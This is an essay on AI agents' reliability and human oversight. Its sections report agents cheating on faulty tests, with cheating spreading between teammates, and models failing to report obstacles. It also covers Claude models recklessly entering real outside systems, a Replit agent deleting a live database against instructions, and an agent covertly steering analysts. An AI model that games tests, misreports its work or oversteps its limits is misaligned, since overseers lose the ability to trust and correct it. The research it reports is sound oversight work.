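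In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), each analyst had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and compare the farms' results directly or compare how much they had changed over time. They could also assess every member or only the enrolled farms, and weight farms equally or by how much they produced.

For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one.

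Without the coin flip, an analyst and an agent might agree simply because both had found the better option. Analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They therefore chose a typical option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative.

Some of this was probably indifference. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that in 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. An analyst with no strong preference lost little by accepting a defensible suggestion. But analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. More experienced analysts were not reliably more independent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家*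 (2026), a Chinese report.

Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. An expert's signature, or even a good explanation, is therefore weak evidence that the expert judged independently.

The agent was also assigned a side on the final recommendation, but the effect of that assignment was only 17 percentage points and not statistically significant. The earlier choices seem to have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned sides on the four earlier choices, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who discusses only the final recommendation with the analyst could miss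 the decisions that largely determined it.

The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject. Nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

Ordinary agents have no instructions to take sides. KIberblick reports that an agent without such instructions made the same five choices in 91% of runs. Analysts at different companies who use the same agent could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

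Neither option was wrong, so the trial doesn't show whether the analysts would have caught a mistake. Using the agent may even have reduced mistakes. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, though it doesn't explain how the researchers chose who worked without AI.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes and an agent's help to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The task contained a trap, because the data didn't record who had left. The instructions pointed this out, and participants had to construct a substitute.

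The agent tended to construct the label for whether an employee had left from the same information it then used to predict departures. It might, for example, label employees with few meetings as leavers and then find that having few meetings predicts leaving. Such a model can appear more than 90% accurate without predicting anything about real departures. Fifteen participants got as far as a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, although four had substantial expertise in data science.

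Participants who left more of the work to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of the result. According to the paper's abstract, they were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% for validity, compared with 51% for the rest, and with so few people that difference could easily be chance. Those who understood their work well also completed only 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others. Participants had just half an hour for an exercise that the company normally gives job applicants several days to do, so people might check more carefully at work.

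The same participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI. More than half of them caught most of the errors that were visible in the text, but almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with its evidence. For example, nobody objected when the analysis reported correlations close to zero and then explained what a negative relationship would mean. Reviewers evidently miss this kind of error even without reassurance from an agent.

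*Looks Fine to Me (2026)* gives a rough idea of how often reviewers succeed. Its 36 participants supervised agents on tasks with an obvious defect, a silent one or none. They resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The improvement might come from practice, or from learning to expect hidden faults. Participants who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did, so a company's heaviest users may not be its best reviewers.

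People sometimes catch problems that agents miss. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had an agent repeat an earlier analysis many times. Nesta's analysts had found that the data violated the statistical model's core assumptions, but the agent didn't reach that conclusion in any run. The analysts had done the original work themselves, which probably made them more likely to notice the problem than if they had only read a finished report.

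### When there is too much to review

Agents can also produce more work than people have time to read. At Anthropic, non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Employees have responded partly by building tools to monitor the agents.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company with 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer. The company roughly reached it ten months later. By then the total number of proposed changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

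| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had also grown, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote roughly three reviews with comments a month, but reviewers' approvals without comment about doubled. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, but He and colleagues have no record of how long anyone spent on the code.

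The code did not get noticeably worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may have added little, or AI reviewers may have replaced it well. Or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures miss security holes, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company's experience is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that human review was unnecessary.

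Human review might work better if people approved fewer things more carefully. To reduce approval requests, Anthropic gave Claude Code a mode in which the user reviews the whole plan before the agent starts. On a long task, this is a better use of a person's attention than approving each step, although an agent can still carry out a good plan badly.

### Weak review is not a reason to remove it

Suppose the invoice agent gets 20 of its 400 weekly payments wrong. If the clerk caught errors at the rates in *Looks Fine to Me*, between 10 and 14 wrong payments would still go out each week. A manager would expect far fewer errors in payments that a clerk has approved, but without the clerk all 20 would go out.

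Weak review can also make an agent look ready to work alone. A clerk who catches 28% of the errors would find about six in a week. If the company counts only those, it will think the agent is 98.5% accurate when the true figure is 95%, and it might therefore remove the clerk. It would be safer to have someone process a sample of invoices without seeing the agent's answers, and then compare the results.

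Companies can measure their reviewers too, by occasionally adding a known error to the work and recording whether anybody finds it.

### Can agents flag their own failures?

Reviewers would have much less to read if agents could flag the results that were probably wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in February on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. One agent wrote a fix, then a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it was correct. The second agent could read the code but couldn't run the tests.

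| Model | Fixes that worked | Average predicted chance | Ability to tell good fixes from bad (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The last column shows the chance that the agent scores a randomly chosen good fix higher than a randomly chosen bad one. This matters more than the overconfidence, which a company could correct by lowering all the scores. GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate would then match its real success rate of 35%, but good and bad fixes would still have similar scores, so the company would still have little idea which ones to check.

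Agents that watched the work in progress didn't help much either. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Asking three models for predictions before the work began was worse. They agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

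Changing the request was more useful. Kaddour and colleagues told some reviewing agents to look for bugs instead of asking whether the fix was correct. In one case, a one-line fix to an online book catalogue failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer had given it 25%, after noticing that the program would leave the new information out of its output.

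Across the study, ordinary reviewers gave 72% of failed fixes at least a 70% chance of success, while bug hunters did so for 45%. That is an improvement, but a company that used bug hunters and accepted every fix scored at 70% or above would still accept nearly half of the failures. For GPT-5.2 Codex, bug hunting lowered the scores of good and bad fixes about equally. It seemed to help the other two models tell good fixes from bad ones, though the gains could be due to chance.

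These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones can do better on a narrower problem. In experiments from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An AI reviewer using GPT-5.6 Luna approved only one of 172 programs that cheated to pass it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied a teammate's cheat. But a program written to give one particular wrong answer is probably easier to recognise than an ordinary bug, so these results don't show that current agents can reliably find their own mistakes.

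### Conduct that success rates miss

An agent may also run into a problem and not mention it. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An invoice agent that couldn't open a supplier's contract might still match the price with the order and report that it had finished. Even if the payment was correct and the task was counted as a success, the clerk would not know that the agent had skipped a check.

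*CoworkerBench (2026)* measures technical work separately from discretion and fairness, which might include not telling one colleague what another earns. Eleven agents passed 95% of the technical checks on average, while people, most of whom had an AI assistant, passed 69%. On discretion and fairness, the agents passed 57% and the people 56%. The people worked against a sped-up clock, so they may be more careful in their own jobs. Even so, an employer who judged the agents by their technical scores would greatly overestimate their discretion.

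### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to find out whether they learn from one another to cheat. Every agent had instructions not to write code that recognised particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' programs, usually labelled as accepted or rejected by the automatic tests.

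When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that began with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling team members that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents who saw this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not see it. The agents apparently treated a description of how the tests worked as permission to break a written rule.

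After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Some of that gap may arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, which makes both the first cheat and later ones more likely. Vaid therefore planted cheats in other experiments. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of these experiments.

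| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No accepted cheat | 44% |
| One accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

Rejecting a cheat therefore isn't enough if other agents can still read it. A rejected program can show an agent how to pass a test that honest code cannot, which may be why some agents copied it. Labelling a cheat as accepted made copying much more common, so agents also seem to have taken acceptance as approval. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and sending honest agents' warnings to the team before the work is accepted.

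It is less clear how long the habit of cheating lasts. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater was enough for cheating to reach 30% on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

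Models also differ in how often they copy an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Seeing one raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's increased less, from 17% to 58%. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7, also an Anthropic model, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

All the tasks were programming problems whose tests an honest agent could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating is probably much rarer in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. But faulty tests occur there too, and a company that relies on automated tests alone to approve code for release would see only that the code had passed.

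### When agents act on real systems

Researchers usually use simulations to look for the more harmful kinds of conduct. Anthropic runs models in simulated deployments where a failure could do damage, then reads the transcripts and publishes the worrying ones as case studies. Because the researchers are looking for failures, the cases show what agents can do but not how often they would do it.

Some harmful conduct has also happened outside simulations. In September 2026 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems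 were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

Four incidents can't show how often this happens, and few companies will ask an agent to attack anything. But a score for completing the assigned task would not have shown whether a model stopped to question its surroundings or carried on. A person who read only the final result could not have prevented the harm, because the agents had already acted. Cutting off the internet connection would have protected the outside systems whatever the models believed about the test.

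## Checking expert rankings against measured performance

In early 2025, the AI experts in WORKBank rated mathematicians' work as mainly H5 (continuous human involvement) and programmers' work as mainly H1 (the agent works alone). By late 2026, AI agents had proved some of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics, while the best coding agent scored 49.1% on a test of whether its code changes were good enough to go into real software.

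The experts were rating the agents of early 2025, so these results don't all count equally against them, even though their rankings may look backwards. If a much stronger agent still fails a task in late 2026, the 2025 agents almost certainly couldn't do it, so an H1 rating was too generous from the start. A success in 2026 shows only that a low rating is out of date.

The table matches six ratings with the closest measured results. The levels from H1 to H5 come from WORKBank's experts, and the scores out of 100 come from the Agent Confidence Index.

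| Task | Rating and date | Measured result and date | Did a person supervise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians' work | Mainly H5, early 2025 | Proofs of several major open conjectures, September to December 2026 | People had posed the problems, and software checked many of the proofs |
| Programmers' work | Mainly H1, early 2025 | 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, November 2026 | No |
| Lawyers' work | Mainly H2, early 2025 | 47% of written answers usable without edits, models released up to August 2025 | No |
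| Database schema migration scripts | 46.5, first half of 2026 or earlier | A related task: 535,000 lines of code moved to a new language in 11 days, July 2026 | Yes, one engineer |
| Code review and style enforcement | 73.5, first half of 2026 or earlier | Reviewing agents told good fixes from bad ones little better than by guessing, February 2026 | No |
| Feature engineering | 44.5, first half of 2026 or earlier | 11 of 15 prediction models had the same serious flaw, 2026 | Yes, but nobody noticed the flaw |

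Legal work had the lowest result of any type of work in Mertens and colleagues' MIT study, although WORKBank's experts thought lawyers' tasks needed only a little human input. The result is an average that includes some weak models.

Coding tests are a poor guide to many other tasks in the Agent Confidence Index, such as repairing a failed cloud service or keeping a data pipeline running, because an agent that writes excellent code might still restart the wrong server.

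### Mathematics

Shao and colleagues published interviews in which three mathematicians described what they thought AI would have to achieve. One, who worked on formalising proofs so that a computer can check them, expected a basic AI tool to search for useful theorems, a stronger one to translate the statements of theorems, and an even stronger one to fill gaps in human proofs and formalise them.

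Agents have reached the last of these stages. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In November, Anthropic reported that its newest model had formalised the proof in 30 hours.

Another mathematician wanted to know whether AI could come up with something new, rather than solve problems that people had set. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can approximately solve, partly answers this. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The agent therefore had an original idea for solving a problem, although people had posed the problem.

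H5 no longer describes proving a stated conjecture. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. People could hardly have been continuously involved with all of them. Credit for the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

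Proving conjectures is only part of a mathematician's job. The mathematicians in the survey also described choosing problems, learning techniques from papers hundreds of pages long, and going to seminars to find collaborators. The 2026 proofs are not evidence that an agent would choose a problem worth 88 hours of 10,000 agents' time. They also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because a company that announces a proof doesn't have to announce its failed attempts.

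Computer checking removes most of the need for a person to review the proof itself. But the software confirms only that the conclusion follows from the definitions, so a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original conjecture.

### Programming and FrontierCode

One of the programmers' tasks in WORKBank is to revise, repair or expand existing programs. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is a close test of that task. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe building the first version with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects, the people who decide which changes to merge (accept into the project). The maintainers wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each.

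The agent receives a short request and the project's general rules for style and testing. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it then works without supervision in a container, a sealed-off computing environment. Automatic tests and AI graders apply the maintainers' criteria to the result. For example, the agent must write its own tests, and these must fail on the original, faulty code, because tests that pass on that code would not detect the fault.

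Some criteria cover "blockers", faults for which a maintainer would refuse the change. A change with any blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of the criteria that it meets. The 49.1% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore an average score. The share of changes that a maintainer would merge must be at least that high, since no change can score more than 100%. If the changes without blockers scored 85% on average, the share would be 0.491 ÷ 0.85, or about 58%.

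A blocked change may also work correctly. In one task, the agent had to send every warning that a program prints through a new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. A user would see the same warning, but the maintainer would still refuse the change, because anyone who later altered the function, perhaps to send warnings somewhere else, would affect only the first line.

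Claude Opus 4.8's scores in June 2026 show how much one rating can hide. It scored 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. Simple subtraction gives its average on each group of 50:

| Tasks | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | Reported | 13.4% |
| Middle 50 | 2 × 34.3 − 13.4 | 55.2% |
| Easiest 50 | 3 × 51.8 − 2 × 34.3 | 86.8% |

The last two figures are approximate because Lu and colleagues report each model at its best setting, which might differ between sets of tasks. Even so, H1 describes the easiest third reasonably well and the hardest third very badly. Claude Opus 4.8 was also much stronger than any model the WORKBank experts could have tried, so when they gave their rating, it was far too generous for tasks like the hardest 50.

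The result also depends on what counts as doing the task. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives Claude Fable 5 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which checks whether a change passes tests, but 29.3% on FrontierCode. Part of this gap comes from harder tasks, since 29.3% appears to be the score on the hardest 50, but part must come from FrontierCode's stricter standard. An expert who took programming to mean getting tests to pass would have had a better case for H1.

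Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger, added 43% more blockers and put more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. The two models had fairly similar scores on the easier tasks, but Gemini 4 Argon was much worse at meeting requirements that the request left unstated.

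A programmer who receives a complete specification has less to work out. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) points to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks describe the approach in detail. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 65.8% on the latest version of Terminal-Bench and 47.3% on FrontierCode 2.0. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but we would expect this gap if agents were better at following instructions than at guessing what a maintainer wants.

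Small score differences between models are weak evidence that one is better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0 in October and 47.3% in November, although it was nominally the same model. That 1.8-point change is as large as Claude Fable 5.2's lead.

The 49.1% figure also does not prove that agents are worse than programmers, which would require scores for people on the same tasks. Cognition's checks often found subtle faults in the solutions that projects had merged. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project accepted. Some programmers' accepted work might therefore fail the test.

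Cognition has a commercial interest in FrontierCode 2.0 because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models. Its SWE-2.1 model, built from Kimi K3, scored 41.3% on the benchmark, about twice the newer Kimi K3.1's 19.9%. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3.1 scored higher, 59.7% to 50.0%. Cognition's training may have made SWE-2.1 better at writing code that maintainers want, or it may have fitted the model to Cognition's own idea of good code. This doubt applies less to the scores of other companies' models.

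### Moving a program and moving a database

Writing scripts for database schema migration scored only 46.5 in the Agent Confidence Index. At about the same time, agents completed very large projects that programmers also call migrations. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and moving it took 11 days with one engineer supervising. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Claude Fable 5 made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, and that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand.

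Moving a program to a new language is easier to check than you would expect from the size of the job, because the old program shows exactly what the new one has to do. An engineer can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. The old version can also stay in use until the new one matches it, so if a mistake is found before then, the only loss is time.

A schema migration changes how a company stores its data, often while customers are using it. A script that splits one address column into four might be only ten lines long. It could handle nearly every address correctly and still put a house name, such as "The Old Mill", in the street column. If the script then deletes the original column and nobody notices the error for a week, restoring the database from a backup made before the migration would lose a week's orders.

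The Bun project is good evidence that agents can write the code for a schema migration, because a team can try the script on a copy of the database, and the many changes needed in programs that used the old column resemble the work on Bun. The project is weak evidence that a company could let an agent run the script on live data. It is no evidence that agents could do either job unsupervised, because an engineer supervised the whole project.

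The index's respondents may have agreed with all of this and still chosen low scores. The task's name refers only to scripting, but an engineer could easily have also considered what happens when the script runs overnight.

### Code review and feature engineering

Code review shows the opposite pattern. Its confidence score is fairly high, but the reviewing agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested performed poorly. Newer models may do better, and the index's task also includes enforcing house style, which is much easier than finding a hidden error.

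Agents can also find faults that experienced people have missed. While Cognition was preparing FrontierCode 2.0, an agent discovered a security vulnerability in code that a project had already accepted. A person confirmed it, and Cognition told the maintainers. This shows that an agent can be a useful extra reviewer, but one success doesn't show how many faults it would miss if it were the only reviewer.

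Low confidence in agents' feature engineering looks right. The exercise on predicting which employees would leave required the same kind of work, and most of the finished models were worthless. An engineer who gave this task a low score might have seen similar results.

### Vague tasks and different imagined tools

Some ratings are inaccurate because the experts had too little information about the task. *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two studies from 2022 in which the OECD asked 12 computer scientists to rate AI and robots on 13 practical tasks. The tasks came from exams that certify workers such as nurses, cosmetologists and metalworkers.

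One task was to create a 3D computer model of an object, but the description didn't say whether the object was a cup or a car. Some experts searched the internet to find out what unfamiliar jobs involved. Some pictured a general-purpose system doing the task, while others pictured one built for it, which might work well but cost more than the worker it replaced.

Most of the tasks with short descriptions received higher ratings than those with long ones. For example, the experts' average confidence was 35% for a manicure, described briefly, and 19% for a chemical perm, described in detail. The OECD suggests that a short description can make a task seem simpler than it is, though it adds that a manicure may really be easier. O\*NET describes each task in about a sentence, so this effect could have raised WORKBank's ratings too.

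The experts also differed in their general optimism. Across the same 13 tasks, one expert's average confidence was 30% and another's was 73%. With 12 raters, such differences partly cancel out, but WORKBank required only two per task. A task rated by two optimists could look much easier to automate than one rated by two sceptics.

More detailed questions didn't solve the problem. In its second study, the OECD divided each task into capabilities, such as understanding language or handling objects, and asked the experts to compare AI's abilities with those a person would need. The experts found the categories vague and the scale confusing, and many answered "don't know". Videos of people doing the tasks were more useful, especially for work the experts had never seen.

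The ratings also went out of date quickly. In 2022 the experts thought writing documents suited to their reader and purpose was moderately hard for AI. ChatGPT came out that November, and in later meetings the experts said it had closed some of the gap in AI's writing ability. Coding scores can change even faster. On 8 June 2026, the best score on FrontierCode's hardest tasks was 13.4%, by Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 more than doubled that score the same month.

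### Trust depends on stakes as well as ability

Low confidence may reflect how serious a mistake would be. Microsoft writes that agents excel at "well-specified, high-volume, reversible work". An engineer who agrees might reasonably give release notes a high score and schema migration a low one, even if the agent gets 90% of sets of release notes and 98% of migration scripts right. Ranking the tasks by confidence would then put them in the wrong order of ability.

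This explanation suits the Agent Confidence Index better than WORKBank, whose experts didn't link high stakes with H5.

### Experts as the answer key

Researchers have collected experts' ratings of tasks for years, but surveying more experts can't correct a mistake that most of them share. In *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) gathered 4,599 ratings from 156 experts in AI and robotics. The experts saw the most important tasks of several occupations and answered the question "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" The four main answers ranged from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today).

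Duckworth and colleagues combined the experts' answers, weighting each expert according to their pattern of agreement with the others. They then trained a statistical model to predict the combined ratings from the skills, knowledge and abilities that the work requires, and used it to estimate scores for 2,067 work activities.

The paper's best model came within half a point of the experts' combined rating for 64.5% of activities, compared with 57.5% for guessing the average every time. Both figures measure how well a method predicts experts' opinions, which the paper calls "ground truth", so a high score would not show that the experts were right about the technology. If most of them shared a mistaken belief, the method for combining their answers could reduce the influence of the few who knew better.

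Some of the estimates are hard to believe. The model gave "advise others on ways to improve processes or products" a score of 3.38, between mostly and completely automatable, although no expert had rated that activity directly. Software in 2019 could find patterns in a factory's data, but working out what to change and explaining it to the staff was much harder. Testing the best available system on a few such assignments would have checked the estimate better than asking more experts.

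### What a fair test of experts would need

A fair test would have to ask experts about what researchers measure, which is usually a success rate. A suitable question would be: "Claude Fable 5.2 has a copy of this customer database and $20 of computing. What is the chance that its script will split all 10,000 addresses correctly?" This question specifies the agent, the tools, the budget and the standard for success, so two experts would be much less likely to imagine different tasks.

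Researchers would record the answers, run the agent, and have someone who hadn't seen the predictions grade the result. They could then calculate a Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the expert gave, and o is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. An expert who says 90% scores 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so an expert's forecasts are useful only if they score lower than that on average.

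The researchers should also check whether the experts' predictions are calibrated, meaning that agents succeed on about 80% of the tasks that experts give an 80% chance. With 20 tasks in that group, the margin of error would be about 18 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 250 such tasks. At FrontierCode's rate of more than 40 hours a task, writing 250 new tasks would take at least 10,000 hours. It would take far less time to show experts the tasks in an existing benchmark and collect their predictions before a new model's results come out.

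A random sample of a job's tasks would be better than the ones that are easiest to grade, since experts may be right about coding and wrong about dealing with customers. People should attempt some of the same tasks, so that a low score for the agent isn't mistaken for a weakness that only agents have. The experts should say separately whether they would let the agent work without a check. If they expect a 98% success rate and still refuse, it is probably because a failure could do serious harm.

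Cotra gave a one-in-five chance that time horizons would pass 40 hours in 2026. This forecast is easy to check because it names a threshold and a date. But it would take many forecasts to show whether she is well calibrated, meaning that events she gives a one-in-five chance happen about a fifth of the time.

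## What makes a task fit for unsupervised work

Whether someone needs to check an agent's work depends partly on its success rate and partly on eight features of the task, each of which has exceptions.

### Clear specification and verifiability

When a request leaves something out, the agent has to guess, and without supervision nobody checks the guess before the agent acts on it. Performance can also depend on how a request is worded. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models the same tasks in several equivalent wordings, much as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". Many of the models did worse on some wordings, though the newest were somewhat more consistent.

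A precise request alone doesn't make a task fit for unsupervised work. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounting and sheet music. Each edit came with a second instruction that reversed it. For example, a model split a non-profit's ledger into one file for each type of expense, then merged the files back in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers could score the work without writing correct answers. After ten of these round trips, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Newer models probably do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

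Tasks are better suited to unsupervised work when they are easy to check reliably, because a check can stop a bad result before it takes effect. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Python programming was the only field where most of the models (17 of 19) passed, probably partly because developers can train models on work that a computer can mark. Work in other professions could become easier to check too. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) point out in *Measuring AI’s Economic Reach* that programmers built their automatic tests over decades, and that lawyers could have similar software to confirm that the citations in a filing exist.

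But even a quick check can't prevent damage if it comes afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from Replit, a coding service, that deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it. Anyone could have confirmed the deletion within seconds, but only after it had happened.

### Reversibility and the cost of an error

If a company can undo a mistake, it may lose only a little time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, therefore want stricter controls on an agent that sends emails to outsiders than on one that drafts them. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students' trust in an agent, similarly contrasts searching a folder for a tuition deadline, which changes nothing, with emailing a professor, which the student can't take back.

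Most of the evidence that reversibility makes a task fit for unsupervised work concerns what people will allow. The Australians in Conjointly's survey, for instance, were far more willing to let an agent fill a shopping list than buy anything. Producing and distributing reports is a clear exception. Technologists gave it their highest score in the Agent Confidence Index, although a report can't be taken back once colleagues have read it. A mistake in a report, such as a wrong sales figure, usually needs only a correction. A reversible edit, meanwhile, can still do lasting harm if nobody notices it until the last good copy is gone.

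The severity of errors matters because the same error rate can be harmless in one task and ruinous in another. Average scores can hide severe errors. In the document experiment, about 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lost at least 10 points. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no such failure in 62% of its runs, so someone who tried it on two or three documents might have seen nearly perfect work.

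*It's time to be right*, a talk by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, sorts agents' errors by how often they happen and how serious they are. Frequent errors do little harm if an agent is summarising emails about a soccer league. If errors are rare but serious, only experts can safely use the agent, because finding a fault in software often takes more understanding than building it.

High stakes can also be a reason to use an agent. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga note that if AI makes fewer mistakes than people on a dangerous task, withholding the AI may be wrong.

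### Missing context and connected systems

An agent can't use knowledge that nobody has written down, such as what a retired colleague meant by the codes in an old database. Giving it every available file is a poor remedy, because irrelevant files can lower its performance. GPT-5.4 scored 71.5% after 20 edits with related but irrelevant files available, and 77.8% without them. After two edits the gap was only 0.4 points, so a short trial would have missed the problem. Document length had a much larger effect. The same model scored 91% on documents of about 750 words and 60% on documents ten times as long. Tomašev and colleagues add that a task requiring more context exposes more private information. Some tasks, such as renewing a website's certificate, need hardly any context.

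When an agent's task depends on other systems, a system it uses may fail, or its own mistake may spread to systems that use its output. Agents cope fairly well with failures in the systems they use. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random and, in separate runs, renamed data fields and changed date formats. Most models did nearly as well as before, although real systems also change in ways the researchers didn't test.

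The spread of mistakes is more worrying, and a robust agent doesn't prevent it. In *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise*, Eisele (2026) uses the repair of a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to argue that trust should depend on how far a mistake could reach and who else relies on the system, as well as on confirming that the change worked. By that standard, a hobbyist's spare computer is a much better place for an unsupervised agent than a hospital's booking system, even if the repair is identical.

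### Dealings with people and legal accountability

People give answers that no test includes, and some of them lie. An agent also can't redo a conversation it handled badly. Rabanser and colleagues tested models as airline agents that changed bookings and issued refunds for simulated customers. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, but these errors may reflect poor arithmetic more than poor tact, so they are only weak evidence that dealing with people is what makes such tasks hard. The recruitment experiment, in which AI interviewers did better than human ones, is a good counterexample to that idea.

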